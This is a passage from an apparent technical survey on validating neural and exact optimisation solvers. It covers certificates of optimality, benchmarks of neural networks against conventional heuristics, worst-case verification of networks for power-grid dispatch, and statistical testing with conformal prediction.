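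The user also has to check that the proof is about the right problem. A VIPR file contains its own copy of the problem, so a separate program should compare that copy with the original data. If the solver misread a limit, it could write a valid certificate for the misread version.

### What the proofs cost and cover

Writing a proof usually slows the solver only moderately, but the slowdown is large on some instances. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added proof logging to a solver that maximises the total weight of the logical conditions it satisfies. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the instances took more than 4.61 times as long. With logging, the solver also failed on six of the 701 instances it could solve without it.

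In tests by Ihalainen and colleagues, writing VeriPB proofs added a median of 10.7% to the solving time, but checking them took a median of 5.88 times the solving time. That may be acceptable for a plan that will be used for a year, but hardly for one an operator needs in five minutes. Checking time also depends on the checker. *PBLean* (2026) turns a VeriPB proof into a theorem in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant. This took about 200 seconds on one graph problem, while CakePB checked the same problem in under a second.

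A large proof can be split so that several processors check it at once. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* replaced a certificate of more than a terabyte with 38 smaller ones, the slowest of which took 356 seconds to check. With enough processors, the whole check would therefore take about six minutes. The certificates do not cover the division into 38 parts, so a reader still has to trust the separate argument that the parts include every case.

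A more common gap in the proof comes from *presolving*, in which a solver simplifies the problem before searching by removing redundant constraints and fixing variables whose values it can deduce. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, VIPR cannot yet certify these changes, so SCIP's certificate covers only the simplified problem. If a bug in presolving removed the best plan, SCIP could return a worse but feasible plan, and the certificate could correctly prove it optimal for the simplified problem, as with bad permanent advice.

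PaPILO, the presolving program used with the exact version of SCIP, can write VeriPB proofs of its simplifications, but only for pseudo-Boolean problems. Reports of how much this slows presolving differ widely. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) reports less than 6%, while *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports 27% to 54%, so anyone who needs the feature would do well to time it on their own instances. PaPILO cannot write these proofs for the on/off scheduling of power plants, because the plants' outputs are not restricted to 0 and 1. A user who wants a complete proof for that problem can turn presolving off, but the search then usually takes longer. None of the three formats handles the full AC equations of a power grid.

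Finally, the checker may itself contain a bug. SCIP comes with a VIPR checker written in C++, and researchers have formally verified a second one. Nobody has yet mechanically verified the checker in *RPX*.

### Whether to use a network at all

The ICML 2026 paper *Position: Neural Approximation Is Rarely Justified for Hard Combinatorial Problems* argues that networks should seldom replace conventional solvers for problems such as finding a pattern inside a larger graph or planning a shortest tour. It rejects faster answers or better solutions as the main reason for replacing a solver entirely, but allows two exceptions.

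A network may be needed because of the system around it. A database of millions of molecules, for example, may need to turn each molecule into a list of numbers so that it can retrieve similar ones quickly, and a network does this naturally. A network may also be needed when the optimisation is one step inside a larger model that learns by gradual adjustment, because that step must then be differentiable. A conventional solver's output tends to stay the same and then jump as its input changes, which gives the larger model no direction in which to adjust.

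Benchmarks from the past few years mostly support the paper. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks and several conventional heuristics on random logical formulas, in which each condition involves three variables (3-SAT) or four (4-SAT). The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved, and its average time on 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables.

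| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Time, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT (network) | 84.5% | 47.5% | 24.9 s |
| QuerySAT (network) | 92.4% | 66.6% | 322.5 s |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 13.0 s |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 3.8 s |

Focused Metropolis search is very simple. It picks a violated condition at random, picks a variable in it, and flips the variable if that reduces the number of violations, and occasionally even if it doesn't. The networks fell further behind on larger formulas. Random 4-SAT formulas usually have a solution up to about 9.93 conditions per variable. For very large formulas, Skenderi and colleagues estimate that focused Metropolis search works up to about 9.8, QuerySAT up to 9.1, and NeuroSAT up to about 8.1 at best.

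The comparison has weaknesses. Both networks are several years old, and the paper lists only a conventional processor for the satisfiability runs, so a graphics processor might shorten the networks' times. Longer runs of the simple search also identified most of the formulas counted as satisfiable, which may slightly favour that search. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain a difference of almost 30 percentage points on 4-SAT.

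The results are similar for the problem of choosing as many nodes as possible with no two linked. *Unrealized Expectations*, published in 2026, found that KaMIS, running on a single processor core, consistently beat leading AI methods, even on graphs like those the methods were trained on. Some of the AI methods often failed to beat a simple rule that picks nodes with few links.

But the result depends on which conventional solver the networks are compared with. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Gurobi found sets of 280.29 nodes on average after one minute and 289.90 after ten. The GFlowNet network averaged 286.46, which beats Gurobi's one-minute figure, and a second network averaged 290.63, slightly above the ten-minute figure. KaMIS, a free heuristic, beat them all. A paper that compared the networks only with Gurobi could truthfully report a success, but a user who chose a network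 on that basis would get worse answers than KaMIS provides.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, made the same complaint about routing. Many papers compared their networks with Google's OR-Tools, which does far worse on vehicle routing than the best solvers, and left the conventional solvers at their default settings. In their tests on the travelling-salesman problem, with 50 to 10,000 cities, conventional solvers found better tours for every type and size of problem. The networks' one advantage was that, on small random instances, they needed at most a tenth of the time and energy to find tours of the same quality.

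Those networks are now old, but later tests have not reversed the finding about quality. In 2024, *Position: Rethinking Post-Hoc Search-Based Neural Approaches for Solving Large-Scale Traveling Salesman Problems* reported that a simple baseline could score the links between cities better than complex networks. Feng and colleagues in 2025 and Ba and colleagues in 2026 also reported weak results for routing networks.

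### Large batches and short deadlines

The saving that Liu and colleagues found on small instances is the basis of the case for networks. Training is expensive, but each later answer is cheap. If training uses energy T, a heuristic uses h per instance and the network uses n, the network breaks even after

T / (h − n) instances.

In *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, Afifi (2026) measured these quantities for a network and HGS, a leading heuristic for vehicle routing. The network used about 1/437 as much energy per instance as HGS. Over a range of assumptions, the median break-even point was about 4,600 instances, which a firm solving 200 such instances a day would reach in 23 days. If the firm has to retrain the network from scratch every 30 days because its customers or vehicles change, it saves only about 23% of the energy HGS would use.

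The calculation assumes that the network's answers meet a stated standard of quality. Some answers usually fall short, and the heuristic has to solve those instances too. This limits the energy saving, just as the fallback rate limits the hybrid solver's speed-up.

The thousandfold speed-ups of the hybrid solver for economic dispatch are consistent with the position paper, because they come from large batches of easy linear programs whose answers prices can certify with little computation. A faster solver would be most useful for hard discrete problems, but the networks are weaker on these and the certificates take more computation.

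A short deadline can justify using a network even for a single instance, if the exact solver would not finish in time. The fair comparison is then with the best conventional heuristic under the same deadline, because many heuristics also answer in seconds or less. A user with spare hardware can run both the network and the heuristic, check their answers against the constraints, and keep the feasible one with the better objective value. If any time is left, the exact solver can start from that answer.

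## Proving limits on a network's errors over all its inputs

A constraint check and a duality gap can only assess an answer the solver has already produced. Someone who must approve a neural solver before it goes into service needs to know about its future answers, for example that no demand between 40 and 100 MW will lead it to overload plant A by more than 3 MW. *Neural network verification* proves statements of this kind. One proof, completed before deployment, covers every input in a stated range, including those that no test would try.

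Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Most networks that researchers verify combine weighted sums with the *ReLU* function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each use of the function is a *neuron*, which is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. Once we know which neurons are on, the formula is linear. But 150 neurons have about 10⁴⁵ on/off combinations, which is too many to check one by one, as with power plants that can be on or off.

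### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network receives the demand d, between 40 and 100 MW, and outputs

f(d) = d − 3·max(0, d − 63) + 2·max(0, d − 64.5)

as the production of plant A, while plant B supplies the rest. The cheapest plan uses A alone up to its limit of 60 MW and keeps it at 60 MW from there on. A tester who tries every multiple of 5 MW will find the network's plan optimal each time. At a demand of 63 MW, however, the network assigns 63 MW to A, which is 3 MW over the limit.

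An exact solver can find this error and prove that there is no larger one. For the neuron with z = d − 63, z lies between −23 and 37. Let r be the neuron's output and b a variable that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 37b, r ≤ z + 23(1 − b).

If b is 0, the constraints require r = 0 and z ≤ 0. If b is 1, they require r = z and z ≥ 0. They therefore reproduce the neuron exactly. With the other neuron encoded the same way, the solver maximises f(d) − 60 over the whole range and returns 3 MW, at d = 63.

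In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used this encoding to obtain the first worst-case guarantees for networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. The numbers 37 and 23 come from the range of z. Larger numbers would still be correct, but would weaken the solver's relaxation and slow the search. Venzke and colleagues therefore spent more time tightening these ranges than solving the final problems.

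### Bounds without a full search

Large networks need too many binary variables for this approach, so newer verifiers calculate bounds first and search only where necessary. The crudest method bounds each part of the formula separately. In the example, d is at most 100, the first neuron's output is at least 0, and the second neuron's output is at most 35.5, so f(d) is at most 100 + 2 × 35.5 = 171. This bound is far too high because no single demand produces all three extremes.

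CROWN, a method that Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, apply to power grids, avoids much of this loss by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. The second neuron's output never exceeds the line that runs from 0 at d = 40 to 35.5 at d = 100. The first neuron's output is never less than d − 63. Substituting both lines gives

f(d) ≤ d − 3(d − 63) + 71(d − 40)/60.

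The right side is linear in d and reaches its largest value, 109, at d = 40. So A's overload is at most 49 MW. The calculation needs no search, even for a large network.

The lower line could also have been s(d − 63) for any slope s between 0 and 1. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient descent. Here the best slope is about 0.73, which lowers the bound on f(d) to 90.2 and the bound on the overload to 30.2 MW. To do better, a verifier has to split the problem, as an exact solver does with plants:

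- If the first neuron is off, d is at most 63. The second neuron is then off too, so f(d) = d, which is at most 63.
- If the first neuron is on, d is at least 63. The second neuron's input now ranges only from −1.5 to 35.5, and its new upper line gives f(d) ≤ 63 − 0.08(d − 63), which is also at most 63.

One split was enough to prove the exact answer of 3 MW. In networks with many inputs, each split adds a condition on a weighted sum of the inputs. β-CROWN tightens the bounds by assigning a multiplier to each condition, much as a dual solution assigns one to each constraint. GenBaB extends the splitting to curved functions, such as the squares and products in the AC equations.

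These verifiers settle yes-or-no claims, such as "the overload never exceeds 24 MW". To get a numerical limit, Giraud and colleagues place the verifier inside a binary search. In the example, the search could start from 48 MW, which is above the proved 30.2 MW. The verifier proves limits of 24, 12, 6 and 3 MW in turn. At 1.5 MW it finds the counterexample d = 63, where the overload is 3 MW, and the search ends.

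Suppose instead that the verifier runs out of time at 6 MW. The search then continues between 6 and 12 MW and ends just above 6. The reported limit is valid but twice the true worst case, and nobody has shown that an overload of 6 MW can occur.

### The worst-case cost

A network whose answers are always feasible can still be expensive. Chen and colleagues define the *optimality verification problem* as finding

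max over x of c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x),

where x ranges over the permitted data, f(x) is the proxy's decision and Φ(x) is the lowest possible cost. The difficulty is that Φ(x) is itself the result of an optimisation. Venzke and colleagues dealt with this by writing out the conditions that an optimal dispatch and its prices must satisfy, which adds many more binary variables and works only for problems where such conditions guarantee an optimum.

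Chen and colleagues leave these conditions out and let the solver choose any feasible decision y:

max over x and feasible y of c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y).

The two problems have the same answer. For a fixed x, c(x, f(x)) does not depend on y, so the difference is largest when c(x, y) takes its lowest value, Φ(x). Maximising over y therefore gives c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x), and maximising that over x gives the original problem.

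The rule splits demand, which ranges from 40 to 100 MW, equally between plants A and B. At 60 MW it costs 30 × 20 + 30 × 50 = 2,100. If the solver chooses 50 MW from A and 10 MW from B as y, the difference is 600. If it chooses 60 MW from A alone, the difference is 900, the largest in the whole range. Because a cheaper y gives a larger difference, the maximisation selects the cheapest plan without a constraint requiring it.

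The proof must also cover the repair step, since the user receives the repaired answer. The proxies that Chen and colleagues verified raise every plant's output by the same number of megawatts until supply equals demand, except that a plant stops rising when it reaches its limit. The rule consists of sums and limits, so binary variables can encode it exactly.

Their tests varied total demand by up to 20% and each load by a further 5%. Gurobi ran for up to six hours on each proof. The table gives the largest gap found and the proved upper limit, in dollars.

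| Grid | Total demand varies by | Largest gap found | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 20% | 3,837 | 3,837 |
| 118 buses | 20% | 69,109 | 69,109 |
| 300 buses | 5% | 651,164 | 651,164 |
| 300 buses | 20% | 582,808 | 9.29 million |
| 1,354 buses | 20% | 578,732 | 235.79 million |

The worst case is known exactly where the last two columns agree. On the 300-bus grid, the gap found with 20% variation is smaller than the one found with 5%. The gap found with 20% cannot be the true worst case, because the 20% range contains the 5% range, so the true value is between 651,164 and 9.29 million. On the largest grid, the proved limit is about 400 times the largest gap found.

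The 300-bus grid has a reference demand of about 23,500 MW. At an assumed 30 dollars per MWh, an hour's generation costs about 705,000 dollars, and the worst proved gap is nearly that large. The model allows lines to be overloaded for a charge, and these charges may make up some of the gap.

Chen and colleagues do not report average gaps for the same networks, so it is unclear how unusual these worst cases are. Venzke and colleagues report both average and worst-case gaps for smaller DC-OPF grids, as a percentage of the cost at full load. On the 118-bus grid, the average gap was 0.00%, the largest in 100,000 samples was 0.2%, and the proved worst case was 1.6%. Their networks could violate constraints, which can make a plan's cost look too low.

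The simpler formulation is also faster. On the 300-bus grid with 2% variation, it cut the proof time from about 22 minutes to 7. Unlike the older formulation, it works for discrete problems. Chen and colleagues tested a proxy for the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. With 50 items, the proof took at most 11 minutes when values and capacity varied by up to 10%, but did not finish in six hours at 20%.

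### Worst cases on DC grids

Venzke and colleagues tested for constraint violations on grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They trained five networks per grid, each with 150 neurons, and averaged the results. The table shows the largest amount by which any plant exceeded its limits, in megawatts.

| Grid | Average over test samples | Worst of 100,000 samples | Calculated worst case |
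|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 57 buses | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst case was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand and more than six times the largest value found in the samples. For line overloads on the same grid, the worst case was almost 33 times the largest in the samples. In about half of the 35 networks, the worst plant violation occurred at the plant that makes up the difference between predicted production and demand, as plant B does in the two-neuron example. Errors at all the other plants add up there.

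On the 57-bus grid, the calculation showed that no demand in the range could lead the networks to overload a line.

These guarantees have a weakness. To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues assumed that any neuron that was always on or always off in their samples would stay that way for every input. This removed about 56% of the neurons from the search. But a neuron with input d − 63, for example, would be off in every sample if all the sampled demands were below 60 MW, even though it turns on above 63 MW. A strict proof would fix a neuron as on or off only after proving that its input cannot change sign.

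The worst inputs lay at the edges of the range, which suggests training a network on a wider range than it will face in service. Venzke and colleagues tested this by keeping the networks trained on loads from 60% to 100% but calculating the worst case only for loads from 68% to 92%. On the three grids for which they report this test, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

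Each calculation took a few minutes on a laptop, but the networks were small. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) reports that the mixed-integer approach does not scale well to large grids and more complex networks, and proposes a faster algorithm for finding the worst violations.

### Worst cases on AC grids

Giraud and colleagues compared two network designs using the full AC equations, on grids with 57 to 793 buses. A *power network* predicts the output and voltage of each plant, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. The verifier cannot carry bounds through that program, which works by repeated approximation, so the proofs cover only the plants. A *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas then give the currents and power flows, so the verifier can bound them too.

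Those formulas multiply voltages by currents, and the verifier must bound each product above and below by linear expressions. These bounds are tighter when the two numbers have narrower ranges. For example, the standard bounds place the product of 1 and 1 between 0.99 and 1.01 if both numbers range from 0.9 to 1.1, but between 0 and 2 if both range from 0 to 2.

For this reason, Giraud and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on CROWN's bound for the worst violation over the whole range. They penalised voltages and currents first, then plant outputs after the ranges of voltage and current had narrowed. After training, they ran the full verifier with a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

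The table shows how far the voltage networks exceeded the voltage limits, in *per unit*, which means as a fraction of the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Worst of 5,000 test samples, ordinary training | Worst of 5,000 test samples, with penalty | Proved limit, ordinary training | Proved limit, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
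| 300 buses | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues describe all these networks as verified, meaning that the violation has a proved upper limit, but a verified network may still break the constraint. A voltage 0.35 per unit beyond its limit would be a serious failure on a real grid, and they acknowledge that this figure may have to come down before widespread use. The voltage networks achieved a proved limit of zero only for line flows on the 57-bus grid, with the penalty.

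Much of the fall from 53.0 to 0.35 may have come from making the network's errors easier to bound rather than smaller. On the test samples, its worst voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The network also became less accurate. The average match between the required and delivered active power at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and for reactive power, which supports the voltage, it fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. The proofs do not cover this mismatch, which can leave customers with too little power. Training took 28 hours instead of 20.

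For plant outputs on the 793-bus grid, the proved limit on violations fell from 3,820 to 4.66 per unit, or 466 MW if one unit is 100 MW. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can hold a plant within its allowed range. That removes the violation at the plant but changes the power flows elsewhere. The proof covers the neural network without this correction.

Reporting only the largest violation can make a network look uniformly poor. On the 118-bus grid, the proved violation was below 0.5% of the plant's capacity for more than 70% of the plant limits, but it was 10.83% for one plant. The training penalty used the average violation over plants, so training could leave a large violation at one of them.

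### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

A buyer could reasonably object that such bounds are useless for screening solvers. The ordinary 793-bus network never exceeded a voltage limit by more than 0.01 per unit in 5,000 samples, yet the proved bound on its violation was 53.0, which is physically absurd. Of the two 793-bus networks, the one with the smaller violation in the samples has the larger proved bound. A buyer who required a proved bound of 0.1 per unit or less would reject all eight networks in the table.

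Some of the excess in the proved bounds comes from the method, because the time limits stop the search early and the linear enclosures of neurons and products loosen the bounds. Giraud and colleagues demonstrated this by shrinking the range of loads towards a single point. For the power networks, nearly all the proved bounds on violations fell close to zero. For the voltage networks, large ones remained even in very small ranges, because the voltages pass through many further formulas. A large bound at a single point gives little information about the network, since anyone can run the network there and see its actual error.

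The range can also include unrealistic combinations of loads. In the data that Giraud and colleagues generated, loads tended to rise and fall together, as they do on real grids, but the proof covers every combination, including one in which half the towns use 60% of their maximum and their neighbours use 100%. Chen and colleagues avoid many such cases by varying total demand widely and individual loads by only 5%. Venzke and colleagues' method accepts any linear conditions on the loads, so a user can exclude implausible combinations before starting the proof.

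But a bad worst case can be real. When an exact solver finishes, it returns the input that causes the violation, and anyone can run the network on that input to confirm it. A user can then tell a real overload of 998 MW from a loose bound. Buyers should ask for the worst input found as well as the proved limit. In the two-neuron example, running the network at a demand of 63 MW confirms an overload of 3 MW, but no demand produces the 49 MW from the first CROWN calculation.

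If the proof is sound, a loose bound can make a good solver fail the test but cannot make a bad one pass. The bound is therefore better for deciding whether a solver is acceptable than for ranking solvers. A solver that passes for some constraint needs no further check of that constraint within the input range. If a solver fails, its worst case remains unknown, and the user can still check each answer and keep a fallback.

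### Inputs and grids outside the proof

A proof for loads between 60% and 100% does not apply at 105%. Venzke and colleagues left out higher loads because DC-OPF often has no solution there, but an operator may face that situation on a very hot day. A program can check almost instantly whether each load is within its permitted range and send any instance that isn't to the fallback. If the proof also assumed conditions that link the loads, the program has to check those too.

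Changes to the grid are harder to notice because they may not appear in the network's input. The two-neuron network receives only the demand, so if a fault cuts plant A's capacity to 50 MW, the network will still assign it 60 MW at high demand, and the proved limit of 3 MW no longer holds. Venzke and colleagues assume that the grid's lines stay the same, but when a line goes out of service, the same plant outputs produce different flows.

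One response is to produce a separate proof for each configuration. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines, so it would need 411 proofs for single outages and 84,255 for pairs of outages. Venzke and colleagues needed about five minutes per proof on average across their grids. At that rate, the single outages would take about 34 hours on one machine and the pairs about ten months. The proofs can run in parallel, but the network may perform so poorly after an outage that it needs retraining.

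### The deployed network

Even inside the range, the program that runs in the control room differs slightly from the formula in the proof. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when the computer adds from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of instances in a batch.

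In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a correct proof about a network's exact formula may not hold for the deployed network. They tested eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks designed to make differences between the two matter. Every verifier approved at least one network that could behave wrongly in deployment. Several of the verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but that only keeps the proof about the exact formula correct.

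In ordinary networks, rounding usually has a much smaller effect. Giraud and colleagues describe a power line so sensitive that a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50. On the same line, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷, typical of single precision, would become only 0.0005. Errors can accumulate over many operations, but they would have to grow a great deal to matter compared with the proved limits above. The risk is greater if the user does not trust the network's supplier, since a malicious supplier could exploit rounding errors.

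Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and apply the same precision and rounding rules. A user who relies on such a proof would need to keep the hardware, libraries and batch size fixed, and repeat the proof after changing any of them.

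### Errors in the verifier

Like exact solvers, verifiers can contain bugs or make rounding errors. One remedy for both is to check their certificates with a simpler program. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker for the verifier Marabou in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

The certificate is a tree of cases with a short linear argument at the end of each branch. For the claim that the two-neuron network never outputs more than 63 MW, three cases are enough:

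- With the first neuron off, d is at most 63, so the second is off too and the output is d.
- With the first on and the second off, the output is 189 − 2d, and d is at least 63, so the output is at most 63.
- With both on, the output is always 60.

For each case, the certificate stores multipliers for the constraints. Adding the constraints, weighted by these multipliers, shows that any larger output would contradict them. In the middle case, the condition d ≥ 63 has the multiplier 2. The checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs and that the sums are correct.

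Marabou already had a checker written in C++, but nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact numbers, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints it received have no solution. It accepted all 456 certificates they tested, which came from two networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that steers a robot.

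On average, Marabou took between five and six seconds per proof and the new checker took about 25 seconds. The C++ checker took at most a few hundredths of a second. A 25-second wait is acceptable for a proof made once before deployment, but the tested networks had only 137 and 32 neurons, far fewer than the 750 in the 793-bus voltage network. Desmartin and colleagues also had to switch off some shortcuts that Marabou uses on larger networks, because they had not yet proved the corresponding steps of the checker correct.

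As with an exact solver's certificate, a separate check has to confirm that the constraints describe the right problem, which here means the right network and range of inputs. The guarantee also holds only for exact arithmetic, so it does not cover the differences that Szász and colleagues found in deployed networks. Marabou does not yet produce proofs for networks with curved functions. The AC equations contain such functions, so users cannot yet check the proofs for AC grids this way.

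## What testing on samples can and cannot establish

Sometimes a user can get neither a tight lower bound nor a proof over all inputs. The best relaxation may be too loose, as it was when plant B could not run below 50 MW, or a verifier may run out of time on a large network. The user can still check each answer against the constraints, but to judge anything else, they have to run the solver on sample instances and infer how it will do on others. The strength of that inference depends on how they pick the instances and count the failures.

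### Planning the test

The tester should decide where the instances come from before running any of them. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen learned methods for optimal power flow on the same data. For each of three grids, the researchers tried 50,000 load patterns and kept those for which a conventional solver found a feasible solution. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it removes cases in which the grid cannot meet demand, which an operator may also face.

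A test that varies every load independently will also miss the peaks. If the loads of 100 equally large towns each vary at random by up to 10%, their total stays within 1.2% of its average in about 96% of samples, whereas a heatwave raises them all at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore includes correlated loads in its tests of networks that calculate power flows. It uses 50 arrangements of lines on a 14-bus grid, each with several load patterns, such as high, low and skewed.

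To measure an optimality gap, the tester also needs a reference solver. If that solver is a heuristic, the measured gap can be too small. For example, if the best known tour is 1% longer than the shortest, a tour 3% longer than the best known one is about 4% longer than the shortest.

The tester also needs to fix the definition of failure before seeing the results. Failure might be any violation above 0.02 MW, a gap above 2%, or no answer within the deadline. If the tester can later relax the 2% to 3%, the failure count means little. Missing answers are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues feed each AC prediction into a conventional power-flow calculation, and compute their measures only for instances where that calculation converges. If a method's worst predictions stop the calculation from converging, its averages would leave them out. Ba and colleagues test routing networks on public instances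 from varied sources, and report reliability, the ability to solve the instances at all, alongside the gap and the running time. They found that this test led to fundamentally different conclusions from the usual one.

Measuring accuracy is no substitute for counting failures. When Liu and colleagues gave the networks more training data, predictions generally became more accurate, but violations did not consistently shrink. They record the largest violation of each kind in each instance, which prevents averaging across lines from masking a single overloaded one. But they then average over instances, which can mask one very bad instance. A useful report would give the largest violation, the 99th percentile and the share of failures, and keep the worst instance so that others can rerun it.

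### What a clean test proves

Suppose a solver fails on an unknown share p of instances. The chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 5,000, this chance is about 5% when p is 0.06%, and smaller when p is higher. A tester who sees no failures in 5,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.06%. For any large n with no failures, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

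An operator who solves a dispatch problem every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. Even a solver that passes all 5,000 tests could have a failure rate of 0.06%, which would mean about 63 failures a year. A single failure in the 5,000 tests raises this upper limit on the failure rate to 0.095%, or about 100 failures a year. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the tester would need about 315,000 tests without a failure.

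The same calculation applies to the largest error in a sample. For a single network, a test on 100,000 samples shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.003% of inputs from the same distribution give a larger error than the largest one found, but it doesn't show how much larger those errors can be. On the 118-bus grid that Venzke and colleagues tested, the calculated worst case was more than six times the largest excess in the samples.

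These figures assume that the final test happens once. A network that fails on 0.06% of instances has a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If a supplier tests 20 such networks on fresh instances, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the supplier could show the buyer only that one. The final test should therefore use instances that nobody has used to train or choose the network.

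*PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid the need for separate test instances. They add a penalty to the average performance on the training instances, which grows the more closely training fitted the algorithm to those instances. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, apply these bounds to algorithms that improve an answer in steps learned from data. They train the algorithm to lower the bound itself, and report that the resulting guarantees were better than the measured performance of the same algorithms without learning. Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, also explicitly trade off speed against the guarantee of convergence. Like the failure-rate calculation, these bounds apply to new instances only if those instances come from the same distribution as the training instances.

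### When the tests are not independent

In real operation, similar cases come in long runs. A test that replays 5,000 consecutive dispatches from an operator's log, at 288 a day, covers little more than 17 days. Suppose that each day's weather and outages decide whether the solver copes, so that all of a day's dispatches succeed or all fail. The replay then provides only 17 independent tests. Seventeen days without a failure are consistent with failure on up to 16% of days, or about 59 days a year. Even this figure assumes that days are independent of one another, which is untrue in a heatwave.

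Choosing dispatches from days spread over several years makes them less dependent on each other. A computer can also generate independent instances, but the measured failure rate then applies to those instances and may be different on the real grid.

Correlation between failures affects the damage they do as well as the estimate. An operator can probably handle 63 failures scattered over a year by calling the fallback each time. If all 63 came in a row, the solver would be unusable for more than five hours, quite possibly during the most difficult conditions of the year.

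### Conformal prediction with nine instances

A failure rate describes instances in general, but a user often wants to know how good one particular answer is. *Conformal prediction* uses the errors on solved instances to calculate a range that has a chosen probability of containing the true value for a new instance.

With a predicted price of 49, the repaired plan for plants A and B, at 3,259.02, had a lower bound of 3,160 and failed a 2% test with a gap of 3.13%. Conformal prediction can estimate how much of this gap comes from the price:

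1. The tester solves nine other instances with an exact solver and records how far the predicted lower bound fell short of each optimum. Say the shortfalls were 36, 37, 38, 39, 41, 43, 45, 48 and 55.
2. If the new instance comes from the same source as the nine, its own shortfall is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order from smallest to largest.
3. It therefore has a 10% chance of being the smallest, and a 90% chance of being more than 36.
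4. With 90% probability, then, the optimum is at least 3,160 + 36 = 3,196. This puts the plan's gap at no more than 63.02, or 1.97%, and the plan passes.

The estimate is right in this case, because the true optimum is 3,200. The method needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the network. But nine instances cannot support a probability above 90%. To reach 95%, the tester needs at least 19 instances, and to reach 99%, at least 99.

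The 90% is an average over possible sets of nine instances as well as over new instances. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that an unusual set can spoil the predictions for nearly all later instances. With nine instances, there is a 13% chance of drawing a set that leads to wrong predictions for more than a fifth of new instances. With thousands, an error rate that high is very unlikely.

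The correction is most likely to produce a false lower bound when the network's own bound is close to the optimum. In the example, if the network had predicted the perfect price of 50, its lower bound would already equal the optimum of 3,200. Adding 36 would raise the bound to 3,236, which is false because it exceeds the optimum.

### Tighter gaps for economic dispatch

*Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids much of this harm. It starts from the same two numbers as the hybrid solver, the cost of a network's plan and a lower bound from predicted prices, and uses them to find a narrower interval for the optimum. Each end of the new interval can start from either the cost or the lower bound, which gives four combinations. The method shifts the ends by typical errors, calibrates each combination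 on solved instances, and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals on average. The optimum must lie between the original lower bound and the cost, so any part of the new interval outside that range can be cut off without risk.

To deal with the trap, the method sets a minimum width. It never shrinks an interval below this width, and it doesn't change a certified interval that is already narrower. In the example, a minimum width of 60 would keep the certified interval at 3,200 to 3,259.02, because that interval is only 59.02 wide.

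Li and colleagues tested this on economic dispatch with three grids, using 5,000 instances for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data. The table gives average widths as a percentage of the optimal cost.

| Grid | Certified interval | Interval for 90% | Optimum inside it, in tests | Interval for 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 buses | 0.410% | 0.187% | 90.3% | 0.239% |
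| 118 buses | 0.281% | 0.103% | 90.0% | 0.143% |
| 1,354 buses | 3.949% | 1.037% | 89.7% | 1.205% |

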